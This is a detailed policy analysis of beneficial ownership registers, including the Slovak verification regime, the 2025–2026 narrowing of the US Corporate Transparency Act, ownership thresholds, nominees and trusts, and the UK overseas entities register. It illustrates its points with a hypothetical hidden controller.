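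Courts have used these powers. According to a Slovak Supreme Court file, the case over the company C.E.N. began with an August 2018 complaint from the anti-corruption group Transparency International Slovakia. The lower court fined two people €10,000, with the authorised person, a firm called ADAUS, as guarantor, and fined ADAUS itself a further €20,000. ADAUS appealed. A post the group published the same day led to proceedings over MEDIA TRADE, another company that ADAUS had verified. In a third case, a lower court imposed the same two amounts, with the €20,000 fine falling on a law firm. Professionals can therefore be held liable, although €20,000 is modest beside the value of many public contracts. All three cases began after someone outside the state read the register and complained.

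### What the Agrofert case proves

Agrofert is a Czech group with more than 250 subsidiaries, founded by Andrej Babiš, who was Czech prime minister from 2017 to 2021 and returned to office in December 2025. He had transferred the group to two trust funds and maintained that he no longer controlled it. But some of its companies had to register in Slovakia because they did business there, and Transparency International's Czech branch found that the Slovak register still listed him as one of the people who directed the group or benefited from it. The Prague Business Journal reported that the law firm that prepared the registration documents represented Agrofert. Babiš dismissed the finding and pointed to the trusts.

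The finding mattered because a Czech law in force since September 2017 barred subsidies to companies in which a government minister, or a business the minister controlled, held 25% or more. According to a Czech Supreme Administrative Court judgment, the Czech authorities considered that Babiš controlled Agrofert through the trusts and that a subsidy agreement with one of its companies was therefore unlawful. The company disagreed. Its spokesman later accepted that Babiš was the ultimate recipient of the group's benefits but denied that he ran or influenced it, according to CNN Prima News' *Babiš je koncový příjemce výhod koncernu i jeho dceřiných firem*.

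Agrofert's German subsidiary also had to report its owners, but no lawyer had to vouch for the answer, as one did in Slovakia, and Babiš was missing from the entry. Transparency International's German branch complained in November 2020, and the register later included him, as described in Transparency International's *Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš now listed as beneficial owner*. The liability of Slovak lawyers may explain the difference between the two countries. However, the British register, which did not check filings at that time, also listed him, according to the same CNN Prima report, so a company's own lawyers may sometimes file honestly without the threat of a fine.

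Babiš was also not a hidden controller in the sense that Brandt is. Everyone knew he had founded Agrofert and put it into trusts. The dispute was about whether a person in that position counts as an owner, and the Slovak procedure forced a lawyer to answer that question in writing. A lawyer interviewing Lund has a harder job, because the arrangement with Brandt is oral and every document supports Lund. If the lawyer asks sensible questions, gets consistent lies and signs, he can argue in his defence that he took professional care. The Slovak law punishes carelessness and complicity, but can do little when a client fools the lawyer.

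Of the four approaches, only the Slovak one tests control. It produces a reasoned professional opinion about who controls the company, which falls short of proof, and it covers a small part of the economy. Ordinary Slovak companies report to a separate register, which is closed to the public and which IDFI, a Georgian transparency organisation, judges to fall short of EU requirements.

### How company service providers treated strangers

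The British and Slovak systems both depend on professionals, so it matters how professionals respond to suspicious customers. The broadest test is still *Global Shell Games*, an e-mail experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. Each message came from a supposed consultant who wanted to form a company, preferred confidentiality and asked what documents he had to send. The researchers randomly varied the details. Some customers came from rich countries with little corruption. Others came from places with a reputation for bribery and worked in government procurement, or had links to Islamic charities in countries associated with terrorism. Some offered to pay extra for secrecy, and others mentioned the international rules.

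The researchers chose at random which message each provider received, so if providers treated a corruption risk differently from an ordinary customer, the reason must be something in the message. They sorted the replies by how much identification the provider demanded. A provider complied fully if it insisted on certified copies of identity documents, and only partly if it asked for an ordinary scan.

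Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, whose governments had criticised the havens for years. This is consistent with the lighter American rules on company formation. Providers were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those that did answer were also less likely to demand certified documents. Mentioning the international rules did not make providers follow them, and offering more money made them noticeably less strict.

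These percentages are based only on the e-mails that got a reply, and a large share got none. If every unanswered e-mail counted as a refusal, the failure rate among all providers would be much lower than 48%. The experiment also stopped at e-mails, so a provider that seemed lax might have become stricter before forming the company, and one that asked for a passport might never have looked at it.

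The e-mails also could not show whether a provider would spot a nominee, because Brandt could pass the strictest provider's check by having Lund send a certified copy of Lund's passport. At most, then, the 52% of providers who asked for identification might have found the controller, and the actual share may be well below that. The experiment also predates the current British and Slovak rules. A professional who faces a personal fine, and whose reasoning anyone can read online, may well behave better than these providers did, but nobody has run the same test on Slovak attorneys.

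### When the bank's file disagrees with the register

Banks and other regulated firms provide another check. Under EU rules that the UK also adopted, they must report a discrepancy when their own information suggests that the public entry is wrong. Vistra's *5th MLD, beneficial owners and Companies House discrepancies reporting*, a guide from a large company service provider, describes the British procedure. Firms must report discrepancies as soon as reasonably possible and may not hold them to report in batches. Companies House then asks the company to comment and resolve the matter, without disclosing that anyone has made a report. The reporting firm learns the outcome.

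Comparing the register with bank records works well for finding stale entries. If a founder sold her shares two years ago and nobody told the registry, the bank's newer file will show the sale. The comparison also catches a company that names different owners to different institutions, a mistake that a complicated fraud can easily produce.

If Lund falsely tells both Companies House and the bank that he owns Quayside, the bank will find no discrepancy when it checks the register and will be satisfied, although both records come from him. The register can make matters slightly worse, since a clerk who doubts Lund may drop those doubts after finding his name on an official website.

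The OECD's *Beneficial Ownership and Tax Transparency* (2024), a report to the G20 finance ministers, recommends that countries draw on several sources of ownership information and supervise them. It found severe deficiencies in law, practice or both in close to half of the 112 jurisdictions reviewed, with poor data and weak enforcement among the common faults. The recommendation is sound, but a second source helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first, and most countries with several sources had still got poor grades in FATF's own reviews. A bank that watches the account can learn things that did not come from Lund. It might see that the money for each tile shipment arrives from Brandt, or that someone logs in from her address.

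### Who may look: the EU after the 2022 ruling

Most of the cases above began when outsiders read a register, which has become harder in the EU. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the rule that required member states to let the public see who owned a company. *Právo na soukromí vs. transparentnost firem* (epravo.cz) explains that the court accepted fighting money laundering as a legitimate aim, but held that opening the data to everyone was not necessary for that aim and interfered with owners' rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

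The privacy argument has some merit. Even in Britain, where ownership details were meant to be open, 199 owners had won the right to keep theirs off the public register by 2018 because they faced a serious risk of violence or intimidation. Police, tax authorities and banks kept their access under the ruling.

As a compromise, the EU's 2024 directive requires people outside the authorities and regulated firms to show a legitimate interest in the information. It presumes that journalists and civil society groups working on money laundering have one, so they don't have to prove it for each company. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into law. Practice still varies between countries. The Czech legislature had yet to respond to the ruling, according to the epravo.cz article, and in December 2025 Brno Daily (2025) could still cite the Czech register in a story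 about Agrofert's sales to a state institute. Italy had suspended its register altogether.

The new rules may be tolerable for someone who already suspects a particular company. Transparency International, for example, would presumably have qualified to look up Agrofert. But the rules make it difficult to run the kind of search that Global Witness ran, which needed the whole dataset at once. An outsider who has to request one company at a time, and so needs a suspicion to start from, would not find 328 circular chains of ownership or hundreds of ownerless companies with the same director.

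## The US Corporate Transparency Act and its narrowing in 2025 and 2026

Congress meant the American register for investigators, so outsiders could never have searched all of it for odd patterns, as Global Witness did with the British one. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. Companies began filing in January 2024. Less than 15 months later the Treasury exempted nearly all of them, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The reporting requirement now covers roughly one in 1,600 of the companies it originally applied to.

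### What companies had to report, and who could see it

The reporting duty applied to corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. It did not cover partnerships and trusts that could be formed without such a filing.

Under the rule FinCEN issued in September 2022, a company had to report its own details and each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address, and the number of a passport, driving licence or similar document. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name their "company applicants", the people who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. This could have helped with Quayside Imports. Peter Lund would have named himself as the only owner, but if a formation agent had filed the papers, the company would probably have named the agent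 correctly, and an investigator could have asked the agent who gave the instructions.

The Act exempted 23 categories of entity. Many are businesses that a regulator already supervises, such as banks, insurers, stockbrokers and listed companies. Others are charities, inactive entities and "large operating companies", which have more than 20 full-time employees, an office in the United States and over $5 million a year in gross receipts. FinCEN officials told GAO that Congress exempted these groups because the ownership information was available elsewhere or the risk of money laundering seemed lower.

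GAO checked the first reason against the forms that regulators use and found it mostly correct. Regulators generally collect the names of the people in charge, though they rarely ask for "beneficial owners" as such. But some forms have gaps. A charity's annual tax return lists its trustees, but if a trustee is an organisation, the return may not identify any individual who controls the charity. FinCEN's own registration form for money transmitters and cheque cashers collects information only about the owner or controlling person who registers the business.

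The second reason is more doubtful for a company with a hidden controller. If Quayside had hired 25 people and sold $6 million of tiles a year, it would have dropped out of the register, and Anna Brandt could have gone on giving Lund orders.

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) gave access to the data mainly to federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement; state and local police with a court's permission; and banks whose customers had agreed to the search. Journalists and campaign groups had no access.

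### Fifteen months of stops and starts

Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. An appeals panel revived the filing duty on 23 December, and a different panel of the same court suspended it again three days later, according to *BOI reporting*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The Supreme Court stayed the Texas order on 23 January 2025, but a second order, in the *Smith* case, kept the duty suspended until 18 February.

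On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American citizens or companies for failing to file, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Older companies therefore never faced a deadline that the government was willing and able to enforce. New companies, and owners who had not waited for the lawsuits to end, still filed millions of reports.

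Later that month FinCEN published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule exempted every company formed in the United States and no longer required foreign companies to report American owners. In 2022 FinCEN had estimated that 32,556,929 entities would have to report. Under the interim rule it expected about 20,000, or 0.06% of that number, plus about 5,000 new ones a year.

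The final rule, in force since 14 August 2026, keeps these exemptions and adds a few smaller ones. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, describes the additions, such as no longer requiring foreign companies to name an American who filed their registration papers. FinCEN estimated the extra saving at about $233,000 in the first year, according to GAO's legal review of the rule, *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026). The saving is small because the interim rule had already lifted nearly all of the burden. GAO's lawyers concluded that FinCEN had no valid ground for skipping the 60-day wait that Congress imposes on major rules.

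### A foreign owner with an American company

The remaining duty depends on where the company was formed. Suppose Brandt, a German living in Hamburg, wants to trade in the United States. She can choose among several arrangements, and how much FinCEN learns about her differs sharply between them.

| What Brandt does | What FinCEN receives |
|---|---|
| Forms Quayside as an LLC in Delaware | Nothing |
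| Forms Quayside in Germany, registers it in Delaware and files honestly | A report that names her |
| Forms Quayside in Germany, then sets up a US subsidiary to do the American business | Nothing, if only the subsidiary registers |
| Forms Quayside in Germany, registers it in Delaware and falsely claims that Lund, an American, owns it | A report on the company with no owner's name |

The last arrangement is illegal, but under the new rule even Lund, the front man, would not appear in the register. A foreign company whose owners are all American still files a report about itself but leaves the owners out, according to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Under the 2022 rule, Brandt's lie would at least have put Lund's name on file, and the police could have questioned him.

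In its 2026 risk assessment, the Treasury called foreign shell companies a heightened danger and stated that the narrowed rule addressed it. GAO responded that foreigners can form American companies almost without restriction, generally by the same procedure as residents. Foreign criminals can also recruit someone in the United States to form one for them. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore avoid it by forming a company in the United States instead of abroad, so it will mostly apply to foreign owners who have nothing to hide or who took poor advice.

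### The deletion and the states' lawsuit

FinCEN plans to delete most of the information it has already collected. It will remove information about companies formed in the United States and about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, based on evidence such as a US passport or driving licence. It will do this only once, so it will not delete the details of US persons who appear in filings made after 10 February 2027. It will not confirm individual deletions but will post a notice when it has finished, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*.

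The Treasury presented the deletion as a matter of American owners' data, but it also affects foreigners who own American companies. If Brandt had declared herself the owner of a Delaware company in 2024, her record would presumably be deleted too, because the company is American even though she is not. The new rule no longer covers such owners, so the old reports may be the only central record of them.

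On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in the federal court in Oregon. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they argue that Congress never authorised FinCEN to exempt all domestic companies, that FinCEN gave only conclusory reasons for doing so, and that the deletion breaks federal record-keeping rules. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun.

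The Treasury has a real argument that it had the authority to narrow the Act's coverage, because the Act lets it exempt further "classes" of entities and sets no limit on their size. To do so, the Treasury must get written agreement from the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and must find that reports from the class would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. Both officials agreed. The states' objection to the Treasury's reasoning may be harder to answer, because GAO found no analysis supporting the "highly useful" finding in the papers that came with the interim rule. FinCEN has since replied to comments in the final rule, which may help it in court.

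The Act's legal position is stronger than it was in 2024. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed an Alabama judge's ruling that had struck it down. The court held that the Act falls within Congress's power over commerce and does not, on its face, violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. When small-business groups asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, the administration opposed them, even though it had recently exempted most companies from the law. According to the National Law Review, the administration's brief acknowledged that a future administration could withdraw those exemptions.

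On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case and a second one (Pinner, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision standing but is not a ruling on the merits. In late November, Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) still listed the states' suit as undecided, and the law firm thought Congress was unlikely to amend the Act before its term ended in January 2027. Meanwhile, American companies do not have to file reports under the Act.

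### The Treasury's case and GAO's reply

In the Treasury press release *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent described the rule as relief for millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The burden is a fair concern, because most small companies are honest and under the old rule each had to work out who counted as an owner and report every change. The Act requires the Treasury to minimise such burdens, and the preamble to the final rule relies on that requirement, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*.

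The Treasury's other main argument is that banks already collect the same information under the customer due diligence rule. In a May 2026 audit, GAO gave two reasons why this is a poor substitute. Banks collect the information when a company opens an account, not when it is formed, so their files can miss the original owners, and some transactions don't involve any firm covered by the rule. FinCEN loosened the rule in February 2026, so banks no longer have to collect the information again for every new account.

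Treasury's own statements are difficult to reconcile with the narrowing of the Act. Its 2024 risk assessment described the lack of timely ownership information as the most significant and longstanding gap in American defences against money laundering. In 2025, after the interim rule, FinCEN published material on Mexican cartels and Chinese money laundering networks that used front and shell companies, including American ones. FinCEN officials told GAO that one of these alerts, on oil smuggling, reflected specific instances and was not evidence of systemic abuse.

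The Act also requires the Treasury to keep exempt groups under review and to report to Congress within 90 days if it determines that one of them is involved in significant abuse. FinCEN told GAO that it had made no such determination and that it wanted to finish the final rule before starting the review.

GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to reduce the risk, for example by using suspicious activity reports to pick out companies that look like criminal shells. It did not ask the Treasury to bring back domestic reporting. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation, replying that domestic reports were not useful enough to justify the burden, that bank checks helped to contain the risk, and that it was giving priority to national security and higher-risk areas. GAO kept its recommendation.

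Neither side had measured how useful the register was. After courts had repeatedly suspended the duty to file domestic reports, the Treasury asserted that these reports would not be highly useful. GAO showed that criminals use American shell companies, but not that a register would expose the people behind them.

### What the states collect

The Treasury has also explored using ownership information from the states. Every state requires a filing to form a corporation or an LLC, and most require periodic reports afterwards. But the filings seldom show a corporation's shareholders, and only 30 states ask for an LLC's members (its owners) or managers, often without requiring the filing to say which are which.

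GAO looked at the five states with the most companies, which together hold nearly 40% of the country's corporations and LLCs. California, Florida and Texas record an LLC's members or managers, while Delaware records neither. Since 2019, Delaware has required registered agents, the firms that accept legal papers for a company, to verify the identity of the customer who forms it, including by checking sanctions lists. A Delaware agent would therefore have the name of whoever ordered Quayside's formation, very possibly Lund.

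A few jurisdictions require companies to report their owners directly. Alaska requires corporations to name anyone who holds at least 5% of their shares, and Kansas has a similar rule for LLCs. The District of Columbia requires companies to name anyone who owns more than 10% or has control, but it accepts another company as the "beneficial owner", so a filing may not identify any person.

New York tried to go further with its LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires LLCs to report their beneficial owners to the state. Officials hoped to use it to find problem landlords, tax evaders and employers who steal wages. But the legislature had adopted the federal definition of a reporting company, including any later changes to it. When FinCEN narrowed that definition, New York's law narrowed too. It now covers only LLCs formed abroad and registered in the state, so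 a landlord can still own a building through a New York LLC without identifying himself to the state. Similar bills in California and Maryland failed, and one in Massachusetts was still under study in September 2025.

GAO also pointed out that the states have no central repository. An investigator could have searched the federal register for other companies that named Peter Lund as owner. With state records, the same search means going through dozens of separate databases, many of which don't list owners.

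### Did disclosure expose anyone?

Nobody appears to have published a case in which the federal register exposed a hidden controller, or a count of such cases. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against illicit finance, says the exemption has significantly hindered prosecutors in telling bad actors from legitimate businesses, but its statement does not document what prosecutors had found through the register.

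GAO's audit describes several prosecutions, none of which depended on the register. The case closest to the register's purpose is that of Luis Reinaldo Ramirez, a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa cartel who set up shell companies in Wyoming. The plea in his case came on 19 December 2023, less than two weeks before the first companies could file. Investigators evidently caught him by other means, which fits FATF's finding that American authorities can identify owners in complex cases once they look for them.

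The lack of cases is weak evidence against the register. Financial investigations take years, and the Treasury ended domestic reporting when the register was only 15 months old, before anyone could test whether it worked. GAO was also auditing the exemptions, not the register's results.

An older FinCEN programme provides a rougher test of disclosure. In 2016 FinCEN began issuing geographic targeting orders, which are temporary rules for particular places, starting with Manhattan and Miami-Dade County. The orders require title insurers, which protect property buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind companies that buy expensive homes without a mortgage. These purchases attract money launderers because no lender examines the buyer.

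Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi studied these orders in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022). Because the orders covered only some counties and began at different times, the researchers could compare purchases before and after an order with purchases in counties that had none. If many corporate buyers had been hiding something, companies should have made fewer cash purchases where an order took effect. The researchers found no clear effect, although an earlier study had reported a steep drop.

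They favoured the explanation that FinCEN did little to check the names or punish false ones, so a buyer with something to hide could give a name like Lund's. Launderers may also have made up too small a share of cash buyers for their departure to show in the totals. The study can't show how far either explanation is right, because it measured whether people stopped buying and not whether the names they gave were true. To learn that, FinCEN would have to investigate a sample of the reported owners to find out who had paid for the houses.

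## Ownership thresholds, nominees and trusts

Quayside Imports can report its owners truthfully and still leave Anna Brandt, who runs it, off the register. The ownership test usually sets a threshold of 25% of the shares or votes, and she can run the company with less than that or with no shares at all. The control test is meant to catch her in that case, but control is a judgement that the company itself usually makes, whereas an outsider can often look up a shareholding.

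### The arithmetic of 25%

The same direct stake can count as beneficial ownership in one country but not in another. The American bank rule covers anyone with 25% or more of the equity, while the British register covers anyone with more than 25%. If four partners each hold exactly a quarter of a company, an American bank has to identify all four, but none of them appears on the British register unless they control the company in some other way. FinCEN puts the maximum under the bank rule at five beneficial owners, four by ownership and one by control.

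Indirect stakes are harder to assess. Suppose Brandt owns 60% of a holding company, Alster, and Alster owns 40% of Quayside. The simplest method multiplies the stakes along the chain (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24), which gives her 24% and puts her below the threshold. This is a fair measure of her economic interest, since she would receive €24 of every €100 in Quayside dividends if Alster passed the money on. But it understates her power, because a 60% holder normally decides how Alster casts its 40% of the votes in Quayside.

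The alternative, which British law uses, treats a majority holder as holding the whole of whatever her company holds. Brandt then counts as having 40% and has to appear. Neither method is always the stricter one:

| Brandt's route to Quayside | Multiplying the stakes | Counting a majority holder as holding everything |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of Alster, which owns 40% of Quayside | 24%, not an owner | 40%, an owner |
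| 45% of Alster, which owns all of Quayside | 45%, an owner | Nothing, not an owner |
| 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of Quayside | 13%, not an owner | 51%, an owner |

In the last chain, Brandt can outvote everyone else at every level, but multiplying the stakes gives her only 13%. With one company fewer she would have 26% and would have to report. Anyone who can afford to form another company can therefore reduce their calculated stake without giving up any power. The majority rule misses the 45% holder, who may well control Alster in practice if the other shareholders are scattered. To catch both owners, a law has to apply both methods and identify anyone who meets either test.

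Several small holdings can also add up to a large one. If Brandt holds 15% of Quayside directly and 60% of a company that owns another 20%, her indirect share is 60% of 20%, or 12%, and her total is 27%. A filer who tests the 15% and the 12% separately would report nobody and might honestly believe that this was right.

The American bank rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers indirect ownership but gives no formula for calculating it through a chain of companies. Britain has a formula, but outsiders can rarely check the calculations. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, analysed 6.1 million entities and found that the lack of structured data on legal shareholders made it hard to reconstruct full ownership chains. The register had also accepted a filing in which one company had 41 registered owners, each claiming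 between 25% and 50% of the votes. Even at 25% each, their votes would total more than 1,000%.

### How controllers fall outside the ownership test

The easiest method is to split the shares. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of five sanctioned oligarchs who each own 20% of a foreign company with a portfolio of expensive London homes. None of them would have to register. If the five are equal partners and none is in charge, a filing that lists no beneficial owner is correct. Such a filing would be wrong if Brandt had spread Quayside's shares among her husband, her sister and three employees, all of whom vote as she tells them. The American bank rule would count those shares as hers, as it would Lund's, but the bank will hear of the arrangement only if someone mentions it.

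Brandt might instead hold no shares and rely on a contract. She could have an option to buy the whole company for one euro, a veto over its budget, or a loan she can call in at any time. The ownership test would miss her, so only the control test could identify her. The British register has a category for "other influence or control", which makes up 4.2% of declared interests, against 41% for shareholdings. About 280,000 people report this kind of influence and nothing else in a single company, and Jofre and Knobel suspect that many of them are senior managers who had no need to register. Zambia's companies law defined beneficial ownership broadly but mostly discussed it in terms of shares, according to Open Ownership's *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency*. The country amended the law in 2025 as part of wider changes to its disclosure system.

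Circular ownership can hide a company's human owner or leave it without one. Suppose Brandt holds 10% of Quayside, and Elbe Trading, which Quayside wholly owns, holds the other 90%. The shareholder list would suggest that her share is 10%. But nine-tenths of every dividend goes to Elbe and so back to Quayside, which can pay it out again. If x is her full share, then x = 0.10 + 0.90x, so x = 1 and she is the only human owner. She may still not control the company, because Quayside's directors decide how Elbe votes. Peter Lund, as sole director, could use those votes to keep himself in office against her wishes. If she gave up her 10%, the equation would become x = x, which any number satisfies, and no human would own the company.

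Company law can forbid such loops, but Global Witness found hundreds of them in Britain, where they are illegal. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, suggests also requiring every company to involve at least one human being whose existence someone has checked in person. This would guarantee a name on the file, but the name could be Lund's.

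The ownership test misses nominee directors because it does not cover directors at all. The control test should identify whoever gives the nominee instructions. Some countries also let one company act as a director of another, so finding the person behind it means checking that company's records as well.

Trusts cause a deeper problem because they separate control of property from its benefits. A settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides which beneficiaries receive anything, and when. If such a trust held all the shares in Quayside, a search for a 25% owner would find only the trustee. Brandt could be one of six possible beneficiaries, with no fixed percentage to multiply. She could also be the settlor, who has formally given the shares away but left instructions that the trustee follows.

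For this reason the better rules on trusts ignore percentages and require identification of everyone involved, including the settlor and the beneficiaries. But if a trust owns 25% or more of a company, the American bank rule treats the trustee as the beneficial owner, so the bank need not ask who funded the trust or who will benefit from it.

### When nobody qualifies, name a manager

Many countries use a fallback for companies in which no owner reaches the threshold, such as one with five equal partners. Under the FATF standard, a bank must look first for a person who owns a large enough share of the company, then for someone who controls it by other means, and record a senior manager if it finds neither. The American bank rule needs no fallback because it always requires the bank to identify one person who controls the company.

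The fallback gives investigators a living person to question, who may know a good deal. But it also lets a company stop looking for its owner. If Quayside's accountant can't work out who is behind a trust, he can enter Lund as senior manager and submit a complete form. Unless the register clearly marks Lund as a fallback, users will take him for the owner.

Britain does not require companies with no identified owner to name a manager instead. Jofre and Knobel found that 1,201,176 entities on its register, 20% of the total, listed no individual owner. About 86,000 of these named another company, and the other 1.1 million had no ownership record of any kind. Some had broken the rules, some had errors in their records, and some had nobody above the ownership threshold, but the data do not show how many belong in each group. If Britain did require a manager's name, most of these entities would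 presumably list one, and the register would look almost complete without identifying any more controllers.

### What investigators find when they uncover an owner

A study of 106 concealment cases by FATF and the Egmont Group gives some idea of which of these methods criminals use. Nominees were identified in a large majority of the cases. The most prominent were informal nominees, or "straw men" (spouses, children, other relatives and business associates). Shell companies were also a main feature, while front companies and bearer shares appeared less often. Besides hiding the real owner's name, some nominees helped the owner get round local limits on who may own a company, or a court order banning the owner from being a director.

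In these cases, company service providers were the professionals most often involved in setting up companies and accounts, and the most likely to supply nominees and directors, but they seldom designed the scheme. Those who were complicit more often deliberately ignored what was happening than took a full part in it. Accountants were involved least often but were the most likely to be complicit, often as the scheme's designers. Lawyers tended to be involved when criminals bought property or moved money through a law firm's client account, and some seemed not to understand what they were helping with. Legal privilege kept some of the ownership information from investigators.

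Relatives may be over-represented in these cases because the authorities had solved them, and a wife who holds the shares is easy to find once the police suspect her husband. The study also has no comparison group of honest companies, many of which use nominees lawfully, so it cannot show how strongly the use of a nominee suggests wrongdoing.

Some countries require banks to report certain transactions automatically, such as every one above a set amount or every one that crosses a border. These countries told the researchers that the reports had been instrumental in spotting irregular activity. Filing them doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance or on whose name is on the account.

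### The UK Register of Overseas Entities

The best measurement of lawful gaps in disclosure comes from Britain's second ownership register. Foreign companies own a good deal of British property, and the ordinary register doesn't cover them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Parliament quickly created the Register of Overseas Entities for these companies. Those that already owned property had until 31 January 2023 to register. The new register uses the ordinary register's definition of a beneficial owner, but a regulated professional in the UK must verify what the company files. According to Advani and colleagues, this check does not cover a claim that the company has no beneficial owner.

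A study compared the UK's Register of Overseas Entities, as it stood on 1 August 2023, with the Land Registry's list of properties that foreign companies own in England and Wales. It checked whether a member of the public could identify at least one person who benefits from each property and be sure that no other owners were missing. For 71% of the 152,000 properties, this was not possible.

| What the researchers found | Properties affected |
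|---|---|
| A trust in the ownership structure | At least 69,000 |
| A company entered as a beneficial owner | 69,000 |
| No matching registration | 15,000 |
| No beneficial owner registered | 11,000 |
| Only people with control, none with a declared stake | 7,300 |
| An unincorporated partnership | At least 2,400 |

The rows overlap, and not every property in them is a disclosure failure, since a company named as owner may have a valid entry elsewhere. But where one foreign company on the register named another as its owner, the second company's entry gave no valid information about the people behind it in 77% of cases.

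Non-compliance explains only a small part of the total. The two databases had no common identifier, so the researchers matched companies by name. They then searched by hand for 100 of the unmatched companies, found 13, and used that result to adjust for spelling differences. After also adjusting for old purchases and properties already sold, they estimated that 3,400 to 4,900 companies, or 12% to 17% of foreign companies with property, had failed to register when they should have. César Poux, one of the researchers, said in LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* that flawed legislation caused most of the problems.

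Trusts were the clearest example of flawed legislation. For 54,000 properties, the registered owner was a trustee. The company had to tell Companies House who the settlor and beneficiaries were, but the law kept those names from the public. For at least 18,000 properties, some of them also among the 54,000, the foreign company was itself the trustee. It then had to report the people who owned the trustee company, who usually have no claim on the property or control over it. If a Jersey trust company held Brandt's London flat for her, it could correctly name its own two shareholders, and a reader would conclude that they owned the flat. Advani and colleagues consider this worse than a blank, which at least shows that something is missing. For an estimated 17,000 of these properties, no part of government received the trust information either.

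The government disputed the benchmark, arguing that the register was meant to reveal who owned the foreign company, not necessarily who benefits from the land, and that trust details should be available only to officials. The researchers recalculated on that basis and still found essential information missing for 31% of the properties. That figure is more relevant to investigators with official access, while the 71% figure is more relevant to journalists and tenants. Neither figure measures how many owners were hiding something, since families set up trusts for tax reasons or to provide for children, and a fund with hundreds of investors may have nobody near 25%.

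Some of this has since changed. In 2023 Parliament was already closing a gap that had let unregulated trust companies stay out of the filing altogether, and the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data* reports a later consultation on opening up the trust information. Criticism has continued. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Transparency* (2025), an MP cited Transparency International UK's finding that about £700 million of property linked to sanctioned Russians had gone unflagged in the register in 2022. The figure shows that the register missed people it was created to expose, but not whether they had filed falsely, filed late or complied with a law that didn't require their names.

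### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the threshold means a holding must be split among more people to avoid disclosure. Five equal holders can all stay below 25%, but it takes 11 to stay below 10% and 21 to stay below 5%, the level that Advani and colleagues recommend for the overseas register. Brandt may trust five people to hold shares for her, but probably not 21.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people choose a stake just under 25% to avoid reporting. The British registers don't contain the data needed to measure this. The ordinary register leaves out people below the threshold and gives stakes above it only in wide bands, and in 2023 the overseas register did not collect the size of stakes. The closest evidence comes from listed companies. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dynamics of Shareholder Concentration and Control in Australia* (2023) covers the 50 largest companies on the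 Australian exchange, where disclosure starts at 5%, and describes shareholders who avoid disclosure by keeping their stakes slightly below that level. Some shareholders surely do this deliberately, but a large fund may hold 4.8% of a company simply because it holds small stakes in many companies.

Some countries have dropped the threshold entirely. Tax Justice Network's *New report on how to fix beneficial ownership frameworks* (2023) recommends following Argentina and Ecuador, where holding a single share or vote is enough to count as a beneficial owner. Critics object to the compliance cost. The group replies that identifying shareholders would take no extra work, presumably because a company must already know all its shareholders to tell which of them cross a threshold. This argument is persuasive for a small firm with six shareholders, but less so for a company with several hundred investors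 behind layers of funds, because someone would have to collect, check and update each investor's details.

The choice of threshold makes little difference for most companies. Jofre and Knobel looked at 2.6 million British entities with an owner who held more than one kind of interest, such as both shares and votes, and found that 80% had just one registered owner. A lower threshold would create little extra work for these companies and usually reveal little about them. Most of the added work and added information would come from the minority with divided ownership, which is an argument for lowering the threshold selectively. Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership in law* recommends stricter thresholds for industries with a higher risk of financial crime. American banks may already identify more people than the rule requires when they think the risk justifies it.

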